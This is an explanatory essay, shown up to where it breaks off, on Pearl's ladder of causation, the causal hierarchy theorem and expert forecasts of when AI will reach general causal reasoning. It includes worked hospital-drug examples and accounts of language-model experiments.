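# When AI will reach general causal reasoning: expert forecasts and their track record

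## The three rungs of causal reasoning and what it means to forecast them

Causal reasoning is the ability to work out causes and effects, such as whether a drug cures people, what a tax will do to prices, or why a bridge fell. It differs from prediction, which needs only a regular pattern. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm very well, but holding the needle up would not stop the storm. Much of the modern mathematics of causal reasoning comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the Turing Award in 2011. Pearl also ranked causal questions by difficulty in a scheme he called the ladder of causation, which other researchers often call the causal hierarchy.

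The first rung of the ladder, association, covers what goes with what. It is written P(y | x), the probability of an outcome y among the cases where x happens to hold. The second rung, intervention, covers what will happen if somebody acts, written P(y | do(x)). The third rung, the counterfactual, covers what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates the rungs with everyday medicine: what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom, whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache, and whether the aspirin was what stopped the headache.

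Researchers disagree about when AI systems will reliably handle all three kinds of question in unfamiliar settings. They disagree partly about AI itself, but they also have different abilities in mind.

### A drug that looks better than it is

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with some illness, half of them mild cases and half severe. Mild patients take a certain drug 80% of the time and severe patients 20% of the time, perhaps because the very ill tolerate it badly. The drug raises the chance of recovery from 0.8 to 0.9 in mild cases and from 0.4 to 0.5 in severe ones. The hospital's records then look like this:

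| | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not take it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 400 | 360 (0.90) | 100 | 80 (0.80) |
| Severe | 100 | 50 (0.50) | 400 | 160 (0.40) |
| All | 500 | 410 (0.82) | 500 | 240 (0.48) |

The bottom row gives the rung-one answer. The recovery rate is 0.82 among patients who took the drug and 0.48 among those who did not, a gap of 34 percentage points. An insurer who knows only that a patient took the drug should put that patient's chance of recovery at 0.82. But these rates are a poor guide to prescribing, because four in five of the patients who took the drug had mild cases before treatment, while four in five of those who did not had severe ones.

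For the rung-two answer, imagine that the hospital gives the drug to everybody. The treated group is now half mild and half severe, and the recovery rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. If the hospital gives it to nobody, the rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60. So the drug is worth 10 points and not 34. With s standing for severity, the two calculations are:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, s) P(s | x)

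P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, s) P(s)

Observation and action differ only in the weight they give each severity group. For observation, the weight is the group's share of the people who chose x, while for action it is the group's share of the whole population.

The second formula depends on an assumption about how the data came about, and the standard way to write such an assumption is a structural causal model. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) defines this as a model that gives every variable an equation with two kinds of input, the variable's direct causes and a chance disturbance. The hospital needs three equations. Severity depends on chance alone, drug-taking depends on severity and chance, and recovery depends on severity, the drug and chance. The do-operator, do(x), replaces the equation for drug-taking with a constant ("takes the drug") and leaves the other equations alone.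 Severity then no longer influences who gets treated, which is why the weights go back to half and half. A randomised trial removes the same influence physically, by assigning treatment with a coin toss.

A causal question is identifiable when the available data and the stated assumptions determine its answer. The drug's effect is identifiable here because the hospital recorded severity and we assume that nothing else influences both treatment and recovery. If nobody had recorded severity, we would have only the bottom row, which is compatible with any effect from a 33-point decrease in recovery to a 67-point increase. The correct response would then be that the effect can't be determined from the records.

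### One patient

A rung-three question is whether one particular severe patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Even the full table is not enough to answer this.

We can see why by giving each severe patient a hidden number, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. In one possible world, patients recover without the drug if their number is below 0.4 and with the drug if it is below 0.5, so the drug never does harm. Our patient recovered on the drug, so her number must be below 0.5. The chance that it is also below 0.4, and that she would therefore have recovered anyway, is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. In another possible world, patients recover with the drug if their number is below 0.5, but without it only if their number is above 0.6. Here the drug rescues half of the severe patients, prevents the recovery of another 40%, and makes no difference to the rest. Our patient, having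 recovered on the drug, would not have recovered without it.

Both worlds produce exactly the same hospital table, and both would produce the same results in a randomised trial of any size. The answer for this one patient can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.8. If a pharmacologist can vouch that the drug never prevents a recovery, it is 0.8. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) puts the requirement generally: a counterfactual about an individual needs a fully specified causal model, and short of that an analyst can often give only upper and lower limits. (The causal hierarchy theorem is the formal statement that data from a lower rung almost never settle the questions above it.)

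The philosopher Tim Maudlin has objected that the line between rungs two and three is blurred, because the definition of an intervention already involves a counterfactual. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) partly supports this objection and instead separates the rungs by the knowledge they require. Observational data and a diagram of what causes what are enough for the simpler counterfactuals, which belong on rung two, whereas the harder ones typically require the equations themselves. In the hospital example, the 0.70 could be calculated from the table and the arrows between three variables, but the answer for the single patient required the exact form of the recovery equation. The objection matters for forecasting because many questions that sound counterfactual ("would fewer people have died if the hospital had treated everyone?") are no harder than rung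 two, so an AI system may answer them without having reached rung three.

### Three abilities under one name

A forecast about causal reasoning might concern any of three abilities, and progress on one need not bring the others along.

Answering causal questions put in words is the easiest to test. A researcher describes the hospital to a language model and checks whether it arrives at 0.70 and 0.60. But the training data may have included this puzzle or similar ones. Leban and colleagues designed their benchmark (a set of test questions for comparing AI systems) to address this problem. A program generates a new structural causal model for each item, together with an invented story and a table of data. Some questions are deliberately unanswerable, and a system earns credit on them only by declining to answer. Leban and colleagues argue that older tests cover only replying to questions in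 text, while real causal work also requires inspecting the data and deciding whether it can support an answer.

Finding causes by experiment is a different skill from the hospital arithmetic, which starts only after somebody has decided that severity affects both treatment and recovery. An experimenter has to discover that by choosing what to disturb, what to hold still and what to measure, and a system that did the arithmetic perfectly might still be unable to do this. In a 2018 interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, Pearl described the next step for AI as a robot scientist that would plan an experiment and answer open scientific questions. The outline of Pearl (2022) in *What is Causal Inference* also lists "automated scientists" among the future directions.

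Another question is whether a machine holds an internal causal model, something inside it that serves the same function as the equations. Pearl told Quanta that a machine without a model of reality cannot behave intelligently in that reality. *Causal Reasoning* (Consonni, 2025) quotes a 2024 theorem that any agent that keeps its losses small across a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Sufficiently robust behaviour is therefore enough evidence of such a model when the theorem's conditions hold. Otherwise, researchers have to look for the model inside the system, and there is no agreed test for identifying one.

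Researchers draw even finer distinctions. *Towards Causal AI* (Bareinboim, 2026) lists five capabilities, including reasoning and explaining, generalising across changed conditions, and learning causal structure. A forecaster could expect one of these very soon and another decades later without contradiction.

The word "general" makes all of this harder, because it requires a system to answer questions on all three rungs in domains it was not prepared for, choose useful experiments, and recognise when the evidence cannot answer a question. Experts disagree about whether gains in reasoning will extend beyond mathematics and programming, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which recommends tests in areas such as law and science. One reason to wonder whether the gains will extend to causal reasoning is that developers can train a system on proofs and programs by checking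 its answers, but usually cannot check answers to real rung-three questions. For example, nobody observes the same patient both with and without a drug. Simulated worlds do provide answers to check against, but how far practice there would transfer is an open question.

### How forecasters state a date, and how anyone scores it

Forecasters commonly give either the year by which an event reaches a fixed probability ("an even chance by 2040") or the probability that it happens by a fixed year ("30% by 2035"). Both describe points on a single probability curve, which starts near zero and rises over time. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, point out that the two forms are logically equivalent, but that the researchers they surveyed did not treat them that way.

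The wording of a forecasting question can have a large effect on the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey with 2,778 respondents. One question asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who had to name a year for a given probability put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who had to give probabilities for set years put it 34 years away. Respondents were assigned a wording at random, so the 17-year difference comes from the phrasing. The published date combines the answers to both wordings.

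Forecasts are usually summarized by their median, which has two meanings. For one person, it is the year by which that person sees a 50% chance of the event, and for a group, it is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses both meanings when it reports that the median expert gives a 50% probability to some milestone by 2030. (Superforecasters are people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions, usually not AI specialists.) The big researcher surveys use a different method. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the analysts fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and then averaged the curves. The headline year is where the averaged curve crosses 50%, and it may not match any respondent's own view.

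A median forecast is not very informative without its spread. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports 22 researchers' estimates of when an AI will be able to work out the laws of a virtual world. Their median estimate was 10 years until an even chance of success. A quarter said 5 years or less, a quarter said 20 or more, and the answers ranged from 1 to 60. The mean was 17 because a few very long answers raised it without moving the median. This spread reflects disagreement between researchers, but a single forecaster can also be unsure, and a wide band on a chart may show either kind of doubt. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends plotting the range that covers the middle half of individual forecasters' curves.

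Resolving a forecast means settling it by criteria stated beforehand. For example, *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025), on the public forecasting platform Metaculus, concerns a stated score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, within a stated time budget. It is scheduled to resolve on 2 January 2030. Thirteen forecasters had a combined median of 31 March 2027, with the middle half of the probability between September 2026 and October 2027. The researcher surveys have much looser criteria. In the 2023 survey, a task counts as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced labs could accomplish it within a year if it chose to. If no lab tries, someone has to guess whether one could have succeeded.

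Once a question resolves, anyone can score the forecast. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. One result proves little, since events with a 30% chance do happen. The better test is calibration over many questions, which means that about 70% of the events a forecaster calls 70% likely should happen. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, conclude that forecasting of advanced AI lacks the resolved forecasts needed to assess calibration. They also find that differing definitions explain only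 part of the disagreement, because people with similar training and the same data still predict very different dates.

### No survey has put the question directly

As of December 2026, there appears to be no large survey of AI researchers, and no question on a public forecasting platform, about when AI will master causal reasoning, either overall or at each rung. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, from folding laundry to solving a famous open problem in mathematics, but none mentions causal reasoning by name. One task, giving good answers to factual questions that have no definite answer, does include a causal question as an example: what causes the demographic transition. However, an essay that reads well might meet the criterion without any causal analysis behind it.

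The closest match is the virtual-world task, in which an AI can run experiments in a simulated world and must write down the equations that govern it. In the 2016 survey, 52 researchers gave a median forecast of 14.8 years for this task, or roughly 2031. The task directly tests whether an AI can learn from experiments, and correct equations would let it predict the results of new interventions. But the survey's example is a ball obeying Newton's laws, which language models can recite from their training data. The task also includes no hidden common cause and no counterfactual question, such as whether a patient would have recovered anyway.

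Other forecasts match general causal reasoning less closely. Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* concerns a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, and only six people had forecast on it. Gartner (2024), a business consultancy, lists "causal AI" by name but estimates the years until mainstream adoption, and companies can adopt a tool long before it is general or leave a capable one unused. Among individuals, Pearl came closest to giving a date. In 2018 he thought that models of reality programmed by humans would arrive in "maybe 10 years", but he gave no date for the next step, in which machines propose and test such models themselves.

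Most of the evidence is therefore indirect: forecasts of human-level AI, forecasts of neighbouring tasks, tests of current systems on causal questions, and the record of earlier predictions. If machines do every task better than human workers, they also do the causal ones better, so a consistent forecaster must expect human-level causal reasoning no later than HLMI. Two things weaken this link. Human workers are a modest standard for causal reasoning, since many of them would mistake the difference between 0.82 and 0.48 for the effect of the drug. Survey respondents are also inconsistent. In 2023 they predicted that the automation of all occupations would come about 70 years after machines that beat humans at every task, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks.

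## The view that training on data alone cannot reach the higher rungs

Some researchers think that a system that learns from data alone will never become a general causal reasoner, however large it is or however much data it sees. They base this on a theorem, not on the failings of any particular AI system. The best-known supporters are Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, who directs the Causal Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at Columbia University. If they are right, forecasters cannot predict the date by extending trends in computing power, because progress depends on a new method. The theorem is sound, but it is much less clear that it applies to systems that read text and run experiments, and Pearl's statements on this have shifted since 2018.

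### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) presents the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that perfect knowledge of one rung almost never settles every question on the rung above. Suppose you know the exact probability of every combination of observations that a system can produce. Many structural causal models could have produced those probabilities. If they all gave the same answer to every question about interventions, you could read the answers off any one of them, and rung two would "collapse" to rung one. A disagreement between two models about even one intervention is enough to prevent this. The definition is the same for rungs two and three, except that you start with the results of every possible experiment.

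"Almost never" here means that if somebody drew a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models, the probability that its ladder collapses would be zero. Exceptions exist, but only between rungs two and three. For example, if every patient recovers with a drug and no patient recovers without it, a trial does show what would have happened to each of them. Rung two never collapses to rung one, because every model has a rival that produces the same observations but different effects.

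The proof constructs rival models for each step. For the step from observation to intervention, the rival can usually have a single hidden variable that drives all the others, so every correlation in the data comes from a common cause and no visible variable affects another. For the step from intervention to counterfactuals, the proof finds two hidden circumstances in which some variable would respond differently and swaps the responses with a small probability. A suitable swap leaves the result of every experiment unchanged and alters only what would have happened to individuals. The construction needs few assumptions, mainly that causes come before their effects in some fixed order.

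Bareinboim and colleagues add in a note that the ladder has nothing to do with computing power, and that no amount of time, memory or data can make up for having only information from too low a rung. Supporters therefore regard scaling (training larger models on more data) as irrelevant.

However, the theorem is weaker than it may sound, because a single unsettled higher-rung question is enough to prevent a collapse. Lower-rung data may still narrow the answers to higher-rung questions, as the hospital's bottom row did when it limited the drug's effect to a range.

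### Two pairs of tiny models

Two variables are enough to illustrate the lower step. In one model, X is a coin flip and Y copies X. In the other, Y is a coin flip and X copies Y. Both models produce records in which half the entries read (0, 0) and half read (1, 1), so collecting more records would not distinguish them. If somebody sets X to 1 by hand, which is the operation do(X=1), Y is always 1 in the first model. In the second, Y is still a coin flip and comes up 1 half the time. A barometer and a storm are a familiar case of the second model, since the needle copies the weather.

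A single experiment would distinguish those two models. For the upper step we need a pair that no experiment can distinguish. Let X and U be independent fair coin flips, with U unobserved. In one model Y = X xor U, meaning that Y is 1 when X and U differ and 0 when they match. In the other model Y = U, so X has no influence on Y.

| | Y = X xor U | Y = U |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Y = 1, by observation, for either value of X | 1/2 | 1/2 |
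| Chance that Y = 1 after do(X=0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that Y = 1 after do(X=1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X was 1 and Y was 0. Chance that Y would have been 1 had X been 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the last row, we first infer U from what happened, which was X = 1 and Y = 0. In the first model, U must have been 1, so Y would have been 1 if X had been 0. In the second model, U must have been 0, so Y would have been 0 whatever the value of X. Although the two models make the same predictions for every observation and every intervention, they give opposite answers, both with certainty, to the same counterfactual question.

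Bareinboim and colleagues interpret nearly the same pair medically, with X as a treatment and Y as survival. A trial would find no effect whether the treatment does nothing or kills half the patients and saves the other half.

In a more detailed example from the same work, 74% of the patients who took a drug survived, against 32% of those who did not, so the drug looks helpful on the first rung, observation. On the second rung, intervention, it looks harmful, because 25% of patients would survive if everybody took it and 40% would survive if nobody did. The third rung, counterfactuals, shows that the physicians had prescribed it well, since about 90% of the untreated survivors would have died had they taken it. Bareinboim and colleagues then construct another model that produces the same patient records, but in which the drug has no effect on anyone.

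### Pearl's position from 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Pearl applied this reasoning to machine learning. His paper *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* illustrates the lower step with a shop whose sales data alone cannot show what doubling a price would do, because customers would behave differently under the new price. Pearl told Quanta Magazine that deep learning was stuck at the level of associations, and said it was "a mathematical fact, not opinion" that associations were insufficient. But he also admitted that he had not expected mere curve fitting to solve so many problems. In an essay for UCLA he argued that machines needed a model of the underlying causes rather than more data.

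The strongest prediction, in *The Book of Why* by Pearl and the science journalist Dana Mackenzie, was that deep-learning systems would "never" be able to answer questions about interventions. Tiehen quotes the full sentence in *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, including the easily overlooked condition that the systems use only rung-one data and have no causal model. The prediction follows from the theorem only under that condition, and is otherwise a guess about what future systems will learn from.

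In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie 2023), an interview for the magazine of the American Statistical Association, Pearl said he had had to reconsider his proof because he had not allowed for training text that itself contains causal information. The restrictions of the ladder, he said, "do not hold anymore because the data is text". He had tried ChatGPT on a puzzle from the book, in which a captain signals two soldiers to fire at a prisoner and either shot is enough to kill. The puzzle asks whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had not fired. ChatGPT first said that shooting people is dangerous, but after some prompting it answered that the second soldier would have killed the prisoner anyway. Pearl graded that answer A+.

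In the same interview, Pearl placed reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program learns about interventions when it discovers by playing that one move wins more often than another. But Pearl thought the program could infer nothing about a third move it had never tried, or about the effect of combining two actions. Chess is a weak example, because a program that has the rules can work out where an untried move leads. The point is stronger in medicine, where nobody knows all the rules. Pearl also maintained that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own, and that a user would have to prompt it again from scratch on a puzzle about inoculation with the same structure as the firing squad.

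Mackenzie ended by asking for predictions for the next year or five years, and Pearl gave none. He said he would like to see a shift from machine learning to general AI, and complained that ChatGPT had slowed progress towards it. He was just as reluctant to predict in 2024, when the podcast host Alex Molak asked him in *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence* whether a general AI system should always reason correctly, without systematic human errors. Pearl replied that such machines might not share human biases, but added "I hate to speculate", because nobody has the vocabulary to predict how they will behave in 10 years. On language models, he repeated that the ladder does not constrain them, since they mix together the causal models of the people who wrote their training text. He called the result a "salad" and said he did not know how it works.

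Pearl again described limits to AI in January 2026, in the episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026) of Sam Harris's podcast, Making Sense. He said that AI was not much closer to human-level generality, that getting there would take a fundamental breakthrough, and that scaling up could not overcome certain mathematical limitations. He also said that he saw no theoretical obstacle to eventually building a machine with human-level generality, but he named no year.

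This is mostly a change of emphasis, though it looks like a return to the position of 2018. Pearl reconciled the statements in The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, another long interview. Language models do not break the rule of the ladder, because the text they learn from already holds information from the higher rungs. For example, doctors have looked at patients, interpreted what they saw and written it down. Given only the raw records, a language model would have the same difficulty as a doctor. So his 2023 remark that the restrictions no longer hold was too loose, since they still hold for raw measurements and never covered text.

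### Causal parrots

Even if the theorem does not cover text, a language model might only be repeating what people have written. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) formalized this suspicion in *Causal Parrots*. An ordinary structural causal model of the hospital has variables such as drug-taking and recovery. They define a "meta" model, whose variables hold facts about other causal models. One variable might hold the fact that the drug causes recovery, and what people write depends on that fact. A system that learns which words go together then picks up a rung-one pattern in the text that happens to express a rung-two fact about the hospital. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that this explains language models' successes at causal inference. On their view, the models recite causal knowledge and "cannot be causal" themselves, and their experiments suggested that the models of the time were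 weak even at reciting it.

Justin Tiehen, of the University of Puget Sound, accepts much the same mechanism but expects it to take language models further. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, but the word "counterfactual" appears in text just as the word "red" does. If x means that a text describes a firing squad, and y means that it goes on to make a certain counterfactual statement, then P(y | x) is an ordinary rung-one quantity. The theorem doesn't prevent a system from estimating this probability and using it to answer correctly. Tiehen therefore expects language models eventually to pass what Pearl calls the mini-Turing test, in which a machine is given a simple story and has to answer causal questions about it as well as a three-year-old would.

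Tiehen thinks that if such a machine passed, it would reveal a fault in the test rather than an understanding of causes, because the machine would depend entirely on human minds that had acted, imagined alternatives and described them. The two sides are therefore closer than the titles of their papers suggest. They agree that a language model can answer causal questions correctly without the kind of understanding that Pearl wants, so a forecaster has to decide whether the forecast concerns correct answers or that understanding.

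The parrot argument is incomplete because text contains methods for causal reasoning as well as causal facts. Textbooks of causal inference include worked examples, and a system that has learned from them how to reweight the mild and severe groups can apply the procedure to a hospital that nobody has ever described. The answer would be new, even though the system, like a student, learned the method from people. Researchers can test whether a given system has learned the method or only the facts, for example by replacing familiar objects with letters. Molak told Pearl in 2024 that language models did much worse on such versions. That fits the parrot hypothesis, although, as Molak remarked, people find the abstract versions harder too.

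### Experiments and assumptions

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) is the boldest recent statement of this view. Fokoué argues that any system that learns only from observational data is "provably restricted to Level 1", whatever the volume of data or the size of the model, and that virtually all current language models are such systems. This limit is a fair reading of the theorem, provided that the system brings no causal assumptions of its own. But it does not follow that the limit applies to current language models. A medical article in the training data may report the result of a trial, which is more than a passive observation of patients. Developers also train language models on tasks where the model acts and a program checks the outcome. Fokoué himself allows that apparent causal reasoning can arise from regularities in the training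 data, which concedes much of Tiehen's argument.

Experiments supply rung-two information directly, so the lower half of the theorem no longer limits a system that can run them. The upper half still does, as the xor model shows. But even there, combining experimental and observational data can reveal more than either does alone. Suppose that a trial finds a 50% recovery rate both with and without a drug. Outside the trial, half of all patients choose to take the drug, half refuse it, and all of them recover. The choosers, who are half of the population, recover with the drug. Since the trial shows that only half of the population recovers with it, none of the refusers would. By the same reasoning, none of the choosers would recover without it. The drug therefore saves one half of the patients and would harm the other half, and we have learned this without seeing any patient in both conditions.

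These numbers are extreme, and the case is one of the theorem's rare exceptions. With more ordinary numbers, the same combination gives a range for the probability of harm. Pearl told Molak that he had not thought this feasible five years earlier, and recommended it as a direction for medical research.

The remaining way to reach the higher rungs is to make assumptions. Pearl's favourite example is that we know, without running an experiment, that the rooster's crow does not cause the sunrise. A person who puts that judgment into a causal diagram can draw conclusions that records of sunrises and crowing alone would not support. Weaker, more general assumptions also help. Bareinboim and colleagues note that researchers can often recover parts of a causal diagram from observations if they assume, roughly, that the true model is no more complicated than the data require.

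Every learning system has some preference of this kind among the models that fit its data, whether or not its designers intended one. The preference may be a good one, but the theorem implies that the data cannot confirm this. In the first pair of tiny models, preferring simplicity does not help, because "Y copies X" and "X copies Y" are equally simple, though knowing which variable came first would exclude one of them. In the second pair, simplicity favours Y = U, which would be wrong whenever the true mechanism was xor. How often the simpler model is wrong in practice is an empirical question. The theorem's "almost all" refers to models drawn at random from a mathematical space, and we have no particular reason to think that hospitals and economies arise that way.

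The theorem also does not give the size of the gap in a particular case. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) measures, in a finite, deterministic setting, how far one has to move from the observations before models that fit them equally well make different predictions. The size of the gap is often the more useful thing for a working scientist to know, because a gap that one cheap experiment would close is a much smaller obstacle than one that no experiment can close.

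### The same limits bind people

The theorem relates data to models, so it applies to a statistician as much as to a neural network. A doctor with only the bottom row of the hospital's table, or only the results of a trial, would face the same limit as a machine with the same data.

People still reason about causes quite well, so they must be getting higher-rung information from somewhere. According to Pearl, humans are born with a template for causal models and then experiment constantly. A baby in a crib shakes one toy after another to find out which ones make a noise. Older children learn from teachers, who mostly learned from books. In some sciences, including molecular biology and Newtonian physics, researchers have worked out the underlying mechanisms, and Bareinboim and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the mechanisms can compute the answer to any causal question.

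An argument that machines will stay behind people therefore needs another premise: that machines lack the inputs people have. This was a reasonable description of an image classifier in 2018, which saw millions of labelled photographs and never touched anything. It fits much less well a system that reads the medical literature, writes programs and observes what happens when it runs them. Pearl could still reply that such a system has no built-in template for causal models. But that is a claim about how neural networks learn, and it does not follow from the theorem. (The result mentioned earlier, that an agent which performs well under enough changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, points the other way, though it too assumes exposure to those changes.)

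Greater intelligence does not help with questions that are not identifiable. If the data and assumptions fit both Y = X xor U and Y = U, even a machine far more intelligent than any human would have to answer that the counterfactual is undetermined, and a system that gave a confident answer would be guessing. These questions therefore cannot count against AI in a forecast, except when a system fails to recognise them. In many cases there is a known procedure for recognising them. Bareinboim (2025) describes a causal inference engine that takes a question, a set of assumptions and the available datasets, and returns whether the answer is computable from them. In 2024, Pearl similarly described causal inference to Communications of the ACM as a set of tools for deciding what further assumptions a causal claim needs.

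### What this implies for dates

If this view is correct, forecasts that extrapolate from scale are of little use. Even with a thousand times more passive records, a system could not tell whether X copies Y or Y copies X, so a graph of performance against training data cannot be used to predict when this ability will appear. The date depends on when somebody finds a way for machines to form and test their own causal models.

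Pearl has described what such a method would need to do, using the example of malaria, which people once blamed on bad air from swamps. A machine would start with the existing model, in which going to the swamp leads to malaria, and change one part of it by adding a possible intermediate cause, such as bad air or mosquitoes. A mask would protect against bad air and a net against mosquitoes, so an experiment can decide between them. In 2023 Pearl told Mackenzie that no machine could make and test such local changes to a theory, but that he could envision how one would. Choosing which change to try is the hard part, since the swamp also contains many other things, such as green grass.

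This view does not imply long timelines, though it is often read that way. In the Peterman Post interview, Pearl said he saw no impediment to reaching human-level AI by combining language models, which are good at estimating probabilities from limited samples, with the existing mathematics of interventions and counterfactuals. If most of the parts already exist, someone might combine them soon, but this might also prove much harder than it sounds, as earlier combinations have. Pearl recalled that researchers in 1965 would probably have said human-level AI was 20 years away.

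The claim that a breakthrough is necessary does little to narrow down the date. If the chance of the breakthrough is 10% in each year, the median forecast is about 7 years away. If the chance is 5%, it is about 14 years, and if it is 2%, about 34. Nobody can tell from the available evidence which rate is right, yet the resulting dates cover most of the range over which AI forecasters disagree. Pearl's refusal to name a year is consistent with his position. His 2018 estimate of "maybe 10 years" was for human-programmed models, and it runs out around 2028.

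Developers who spend more on training add new kinds of data as well as more of the same. The new kinds include reports of experiments, simulated worlds and records of what the system's own actions caused. To the extent that spending buys higher-rung information, spending trends are relevant to when AI will reach general causal reasoning, and the theorem gives no reason to ignore them.

Pearl's preferred test would help distinguish these possibilities. He would give a system raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, let it run some experiments, block its access to what people have written on the internet, and ask what it had found out. Success would count heavily against the view that a breakthrough is still missing. Failure would be harder to interpret because the test is severe. Human scientists do not start from raw data either, and they learned most of what they know about smoking and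 cancer by reading.

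## The view that causal reasoning emerges from training and is near

Other researchers expect AI systems to acquire causal reasoning as they are trained to do more things in more settings, without a separate breakthrough. This view has no single leading advocate like Pearl. Its support comes from experiments with language models, two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind, and forecasts by people who founded or ran AI laboratories. Only the forecasts include dates, and most of them are about something other than causal reasoning.

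The argument starts from Pearl's 2023 concession that modern training data are not confined to the first rung. They include causal descriptions, records of other people's experiments and, through reinforcement learning, the results of the model's own actions. When a model debugging a program changes only one line and reruns the program, it intervenes in Pearl's sense. It can also restore the program to its earlier state and rerun the same case with one thing different. Nobody can do that with a patient, so software is one of the few places where a system can observe the answers to rung-three questions.

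### Two causality researchers and GPT-4

Emre Kıcıman and Amit Sharma had worked on causal inference at Microsoft for years before language models became good at it. In a 2023 episode of Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers*, they described how they had changed their minds. Sharma said he had been "quite smug" when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, because he thought causal conclusions required data from interventions and language models had only observations. He asked ChatGPT whether smoking causes lung cancer and whether lung cancer causes smoking, and it answered both correctly. After going through the other standard examples in his field, he spent several nights wondering what was left for him to do as a researcher.

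Correct answers to those questions prove little, since the claim that smoking causes cancer appears in countless documents. Kıcıman and Sharma then asked harder questions about short stories that causality researchers had collected to expose difficulties in the idea of a cause. In one story, Alice catches a ball that was flying towards a brick wall with a window behind it. Her catch was sufficient to save the window but not necessary, because the wall would have stopped the ball. GPT-3.5 did badly at telling necessary causes from sufficient ones, while GPT-4 was right about 86% of the time. Because the stories were well known, the two researchers wrote a new set about laboratory accidents, and GPT-4 did equally well on those.

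Whether a cause was necessary is a rung-three question, because answering it depends on what would have happened without the cause. But each story explains how everything in it works, so GPT-4, like ChatGPT with Pearl's firing squad, received the equations in words and only had to apply them.

In other experiments, GPT-4 judged which of two real-world variables causes the other. Kıcıman could not say how likely it was to have memorised the fact. He could say only that GPT-4 could recall a fact it had seen and use it in the right context. This is close to the causal-parrot hypothesis, although he found the ability much more useful than the word "parrot" suggests.

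### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

A system that can only recall causal facts will not discover new ones. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could learn how to discover new causal facts just by reading about experiments.

They built a simulated system of five variables, A to E, in which some variables influenced others. The links and their strengths changed in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn and recorded what happened to the rest. It then used the results to push one chosen variable as high as possible. During training, a neural network took no actions of its own and only learned to predict the expert's next move. In every training episode, D had no influence on E, direct or indirect.

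Lampinen and colleagues then let the learner act for itself in systems where E depended most strongly on D, or on other variables acting through D, and told it to maximise E. It earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were also closer to the best ones than those of four simpler rules, including two that used only correlations. It had therefore learned a way to find out which variables influence others, and could apply it to a link absent from its training data. In a larger version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the learner experimented on exactly those five, even in combinations that were new to it.

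The last test used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The test was a game in which one feature of an object (colour, shape or texture) determines the reward, and the player has to experiment to find out which. The prompt contained four worked examples covering only two of the features. Chinchilla could still identify the third feature when it was the right one if the examples included explanations or written reasoning, and it did so most reliably when they included both.

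None of this contradicts the causal hierarchy theorem, because the expert's records contain interventions. Lampinen and colleagues point out that experimental results are still evidence from interventions when somebody else reads about them. That is a good answer to Pearl's 2018 position, but a weaker one to his later demand that a machine should propose and test changes to a theory. Setting every variable once was enough to reveal everything about these small systems, and the learner was given the list of variables, whereas the people who blamed malaria on bad air did not know to consider mosquitoes.

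### Why a robust agent must have a causal model

The experiments show that ordinary training can produce some causal skill. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved the more general result mentioned earlier, that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions under a large enough set of interventions. An intervention might fix a variable at some value or add noise to it. A decision is good if its regret is small, meaning it does almost as well as the best possible one. The theorem applies to any agent, regardless of how it works or was trained.

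The proof reconstructs the causal model from the agent's choices alone. In the earlier hospital example, suppose an agent decides whether to reserve a bed for a patient for next week. Reserving the bed earns one point if the patient has not recovered by then and loses one point if the patient has. Not reserving it earns nothing.

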